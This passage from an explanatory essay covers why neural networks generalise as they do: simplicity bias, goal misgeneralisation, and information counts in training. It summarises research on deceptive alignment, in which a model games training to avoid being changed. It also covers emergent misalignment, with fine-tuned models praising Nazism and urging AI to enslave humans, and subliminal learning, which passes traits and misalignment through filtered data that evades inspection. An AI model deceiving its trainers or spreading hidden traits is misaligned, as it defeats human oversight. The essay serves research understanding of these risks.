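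The strength of the bias matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions that take K bits to describe grows as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of an ordinary untrained network computing any particular one falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of 120 bits would together be 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

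Earlier researchers couldn't vary this bias enough to test whether it causes good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues did so by using tanh units, for which larger starting weights weaken the bias. They trained ten-layer networks from 1,000 random starts until they fit all 64 training labels, then tested them on the other 64 patterns. When the correct function was simple, networks with small starting weights made far fewer errors than those with starting weights eight times as large. When it was complex, both did poorly. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but that wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones.

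Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent moves, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the bias. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without using gradient descent. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in untrained networks by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the sample. This prediction matched the main trends in the trained networks. Networks with larger starting weights also generalised worse on handwritten digits and small photographs, though those tasks have too many possible functions for the same calculation.

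"Simple" here means simple for a network. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a thesis, studies a simplified network that corresponds exactly to a type of logical formula, a list of conditions joined by "or". For example, "inputs 1 and 2 are on, or input 5 is off" has two conditions. The probability of a function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Weight decay strengthens the preference for short formulas and significantly improves generalisation. But the network generalises badly on the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. A program for parity takes one line, but a formula of this type for seven inputs needs 64 conditions, each mentioning all seven.

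A bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. Mingard reports that the probabilities of functions follow Zipf's law, under which the second most likely function is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. He proves that efficient learning requires roughly this pattern. If the probabilities fall more slowly, errors remain on new data, and if they fall faster, the learner can't fit many of the functions it might need to learn.

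### Data, simplicity and the route of training

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour comes from each source. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, attributed most of it to the data in a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. He wrote that models of different designs end up behaving almost alike if they are trained for long enough on the same data, and gave image generators as an example.

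This is plausible for inputs that the data cover densely. Once a learner has seen all 128 answers, no bias can change them. But the models Betker compared were all neural networks trained by gradient descent. If they share a bias, they would agree even where the data don't determine the answer, so their agreement doesn't show that the data determined it.

A second view gives simplicity the larger role. In the discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius suggests that fitting a large network to data roughly imitates Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction considers every possible program and counts a program half as much for each extra bit of length. Simple solutions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so they take up more of the space that training searches. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise see Solomonoff induction as the ideal that general-purpose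 models approach. They acknowledge that no computer can carry it out, and that it remains open whether networks favour all short programs.

Dmitry objects in the same discussion that gradient descent must also be able to find the solution. His example is parity with a hidden set of relevant inputs. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant ones are on. Naming the relevant inputs takes 100 bits, so slightly more than 100 random examples are normally enough to identify them, and a computer can find them almost instantly by solving linear equations. But a model that uses all the relevant inputs except one is right only half the time, as is a model that uses a completely wrong set. The nearly correct model has no lower loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

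The sample contains the answer and the rule is short, yet ordinary training fails to find it. Dmitry concluded that a chain of gradual improvements has to connect a typical starting point to the final solution. Lucius agreed and described his own account as a simplified first approximation. Neither offered measurements.

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) gives an experimental example of how the route taken in training affects what a network learns. Some networks learn a function of yes-or-no inputs in order of increasing complexity, starting with terms that involve a single input and then adding products of two, three and so on. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, the correct rule is to multiply the first two inputs, and the first input is +1 in every training example. Copying the second input fits the data equally well and involves only one input, so a network that learns simple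 terms first will settle on that rule and be wrong on every new example in which the first input is −1. Some architectures didn't follow the predicted order.

The evidence that training favours simple solutions is strongest in small or very wide networks. Mingard found that training these networks is much like drawing random weights until some fit the data, but that this resemblance fades in networks that learn new features. Mingard and colleagues expect that biases from the optimiser contributed to models such as GPT-4, so they can't determine from their seven-input results how much the route training takes matters in those models.

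### The same score with different behaviour

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used the term "underspecification" for cases where a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but differ in other ways. They trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seeds. Within a group, accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test images but varied more on altered photographs or on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ordinary test couldn't reveal these differences because its images were the same kind as the training images.

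Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a training signal can also leave open which goal an agent learns. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this behaviour much rarer.

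It takes 1 bit to state whether the reward came from the coin or from the end of the level. The original training levels contained 0 bits about this, because both goals would have earned the same reward every time. Ten times as many levels of the same kind would have given the agent more information about obstacles but none about the goal.

### Two paths for an objective

A more capable model might learn what its trainers want by reading about it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers this theoretically for trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Information about the training objective can enter such a model in two ways. Gradient steps can write the objective into the weights as the goal the model pursues, or the model can infer the objective from its inputs as a fact about the world.

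Suppose a company wants a writing assistant to follow its style guide. It could train the assistant on thousands of edited documents until the weights contain the rules. Or it could train the assistant to follow whatever guide is in the prompt, and supply a guide of 100,000 bits with each request. The two assistants may produce identical text, although the second has only a general instruction in its weights to follow the guide in the prompt. If the company changes its guide, the second assistant can follow the new one immediately, while the first needs more training.

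Conversely, models with nearly the same information can behave differently. A chess program that scores each position and picks the move with the highest score plays to win. Flipping one sign, a 1-bit change, makes it pick the lowest score and play to lose, though it still holds the same megabytes of information about chess.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about a harder case, which they called deceptive alignment. A model might pursue an objective other than the training objective, infer what training rewards, and act accordingly only to keep training from changing it. Its weights could contain as much information about the training objective as those of a model that does pursue it, and the two could earn the same rewards throughout training. Counting the bits wouldn't show how either model uses them.

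### Insecure code and broad misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, first released in February 2025) describes fine-tuning that changed a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. Afterwards, more than 80% of the model's answers to new requests of the same kind were insecure.

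They then asked the model a selected set of harmless questions on subjects other than programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology, dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

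Betley and colleagues ran controls that narrow down the cause of the misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models still usually refused such requests. The most informative control kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. This didn't produce similar misalignment either, so the effect can't depend only on the code the model learned to write. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the answers imply.

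The changed request also affects how many bits the answers contain for this model. Suppose the original model would include a given flaw with probability 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request for insecure code. The flaw's surprisal is 6.6 bits after the ordinary request and 0.15 bits after the request for insecure code, and the error signal is also much larger after the ordinary request. This may be why the data set with requests for insecure code changes the model less, but it doesn't explain why the one with ordinary requests affects answers about politics.

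In another experiment, Betley and colleagues used number sequences as the fine-tuning data. They had a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" continue lists of numbers, then removed the instructions from the data. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on them also caused misalignment, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model with no instructions, or with instructions to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

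Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a remedy. Betley and colleagues tested versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code differed first on the coding task, then in misalignment after about 40 steps, but the ability to write insecure code kept improving as misalignment grew. The effect also appeared in a version of the model that hadn't been trained as an assistant, so assistant training isn't necessary for it.

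Betley and colleagues report that other teams have since produced the effect with data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared at rates of up to 40%, and in models with as few as 500 million weights. Most of these data sets were at least partly synthetic. One study used incorrect answers that people had written, and found that misalignment was strongly associated with incoherent answers from the models.

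Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least as well and were less broadly misaligned. They also found that the models' activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. Part of the outcome therefore seems to depend on how the starting model represents the questions.

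### Owls in lists of numbers

The sequences with 666 and 911 contain hints that a person could notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass between models when no such hints remain. They announced their first results in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 and published a larger study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

The main experiment works as follows:

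1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to prefer owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation in the right format.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, without any instruction about owls.

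The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Tests with ten animals and trees gave similar results. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no shift, and training on numbers from teachers with other favourites didn't make students name the target animal more often.

Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with strong associations. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. The student's rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

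By the data processing inequality, the lists must contain information about the teacher's trait, since nothing else connects the teacher's instruction to the student. They needn't contain much, since picking one favourite out of ten takes 3.3 bits. The researchers call the filtered data "semantically unrelated" because the text doesn't mention the trait or anything associated with it, but the mutual information between the text and the trait can still be above zero.

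But most models can't use this information. The trait generally didn't pass between a teacher and student that started from different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly have the same starting weights, were an exception. Putting the lists in the prompt also had no effect, even in a model that acquired the trait when trained on them.

A toy example shows why the starting point matters. A teacher and two students each have two trainable weights, w1 and w2, which begin at zero. The first weight is also the model's "owl score". Each model produces outputs on two number prompts, A and B, and its random start determines how those outputs depend on both weights. The teacher's w1 rises to 0.1, which raises its output by 0.1 on both prompts. The students train only to match those two outputs.

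| Model | Output on A | Output on B | Weights after training | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | w1 + 2w2 | w1 − 2w2 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 |
| Student with the same start | w1 + 2w2 | w1 − 2w2 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 |
| Student with a different start | 2w1 + w2 | −2w1 + w2 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 |

Both students match the teacher's numbers perfectly, but only the one with the same initial weights as the teacher gets the higher owl score. In the other student, the same data change a weight unrelated to owls.

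Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for small steps. Let Δ be the teacher's change to the shared starting weights, and g the slopes of the output on some prompt with respect to each weight. The teacher's output on that prompt then shifts by about g·Δ, the sum over all weights of slope times change. If the student trains to match this output with a squared-error loss, one gradient step moves its weights by a positive multiple of (g·Δ) × g. The part of this step that lies along the teacher's change is proportional to

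(g·Δ) × (g·Δ) = (g·Δ)²

which is never negative. If Δ came from a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a loss for not naming owls, the student's step lowers that loss too, except in the special case where g·Δ is zero. A student with a different start has different slopes, and the square disappears.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect after thousands of steps. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher's instructions changed but its weights didn't. A test with handwritten digits fits the theorem's assumptions more closely. The teacher learned to classify digits, but it also had extra outputs not used for that task. The student trained only to match these extra outputs on random images, and still became highly accurate at recognising digits. This worked only if the student and teacher started with the same weights, or with weights that produced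 the same behaviour.

That last condition widened the original claim. In their 2025 summary, Cloud and colleagues had said the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. A summary of the research on DAIR.AI's academy site also lists a 2026 attack by Draganov and colleagues that passes traits between different model families through training data. If that attack uses the same mechanism, a shared starting point matters less than the main experiments suggest. The attack may instead use patterns that affect many models in similar ways.

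The effect is also less reliable outside OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models, but not for every animal, for unknown reasons. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning procedure. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

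The results still show that the information a data set provides depends on the receiver, much as it did in the second section's example of the random seed and the single weight. A shared start contains no information about owls, but it lets the student recover what the numbers contain. This happens during training, so a person inspecting the lists or a filter looking for suspicious words may find nothing.

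### Counting bits from the starting model

A defender of the information view can reply that these cases only rule out a count that ignores the starting model. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues already depends on the starting weights. Ebtekar and colleagues also define information relative to a "vantage point", which is everything a learner can already access and can include pretrained weights. They prove that another predictor can outperform their ideal one only to the extent that its program contains further information about the data.

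By this measure, a large change in behaviour may need very few bits. GPT-4o's pretraining text contained many malicious characters and much harmful advice. If the model can already produce such answers, fine-tuning only has to make them more likely. In the 13-parameter experiment described earlier, 208 bits noticeably changed how well a model solved maths problems, and a change in tone might take fewer. The reply also fits with the number lists failing to pass traits between unrelated models, since a code written for one starting model needn't have the same meaning for another.

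But explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. Excess description length counts only losses on examples like the training data, which in the owl experiment are lists of numbers. Two students could have identical losses on the lists throughout training, and so the same excess, even if only one of them named owls. This happens with the two students in the toy model if they learn at the same rate. For the insecure-code model, the excess would measure how well it had learned to write insecure code, not how it answered the questions about AI and humanity.

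Description length could predict emergent misalignment if someone compared, in advance, a solution that gives harmful answers in general with one that writes insecure code but changes nothing else. The narrow solution might take extra bits because the model has to store the exception. If the general solution has the shorter description relative to the starting model, a bias towards short descriptions predicts broad misalignment. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues made a related comparison using models that gave bad advice. They trained a model to misbehave only within the narrow subject by penalising changes elsewhere. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances. This supports the idea, but they measured loss and stability, not bits, and they already knew that broad misalignment occurs.

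Another risk is choosing the description language to suit the result. If a model generalises broadly, one can say that the broad rule was simple for that model, and if it generalises narrowly, one can say the same of the narrow rule. Ebtekar and colleagues recognise this problem when they write that "simplicity" can seem "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". Their solution is to define simplicity relative to what the learner can access. For a language model, this would require measuring what its weights make easy to describe before seeing the results of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' predictions from earlier activations show that the starting model contains useful evidence of this sort, but they didn't express it as a code length.

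For subliminal learning, the bit count gives a necessary condition. If a data set has less than 3.3 bits of information about the teacher's favourite, no student can reliably learn from it which of ten equally likely animals or trees the teacher prefers. Above that minimum, the count doesn't predict which students will acquire the preference. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues predicts that students with the teacher's starting weights will move towards the teacher's trait, at least for small steps. This prediction depends on the directions of the gradients, which the bit count doesn't record.
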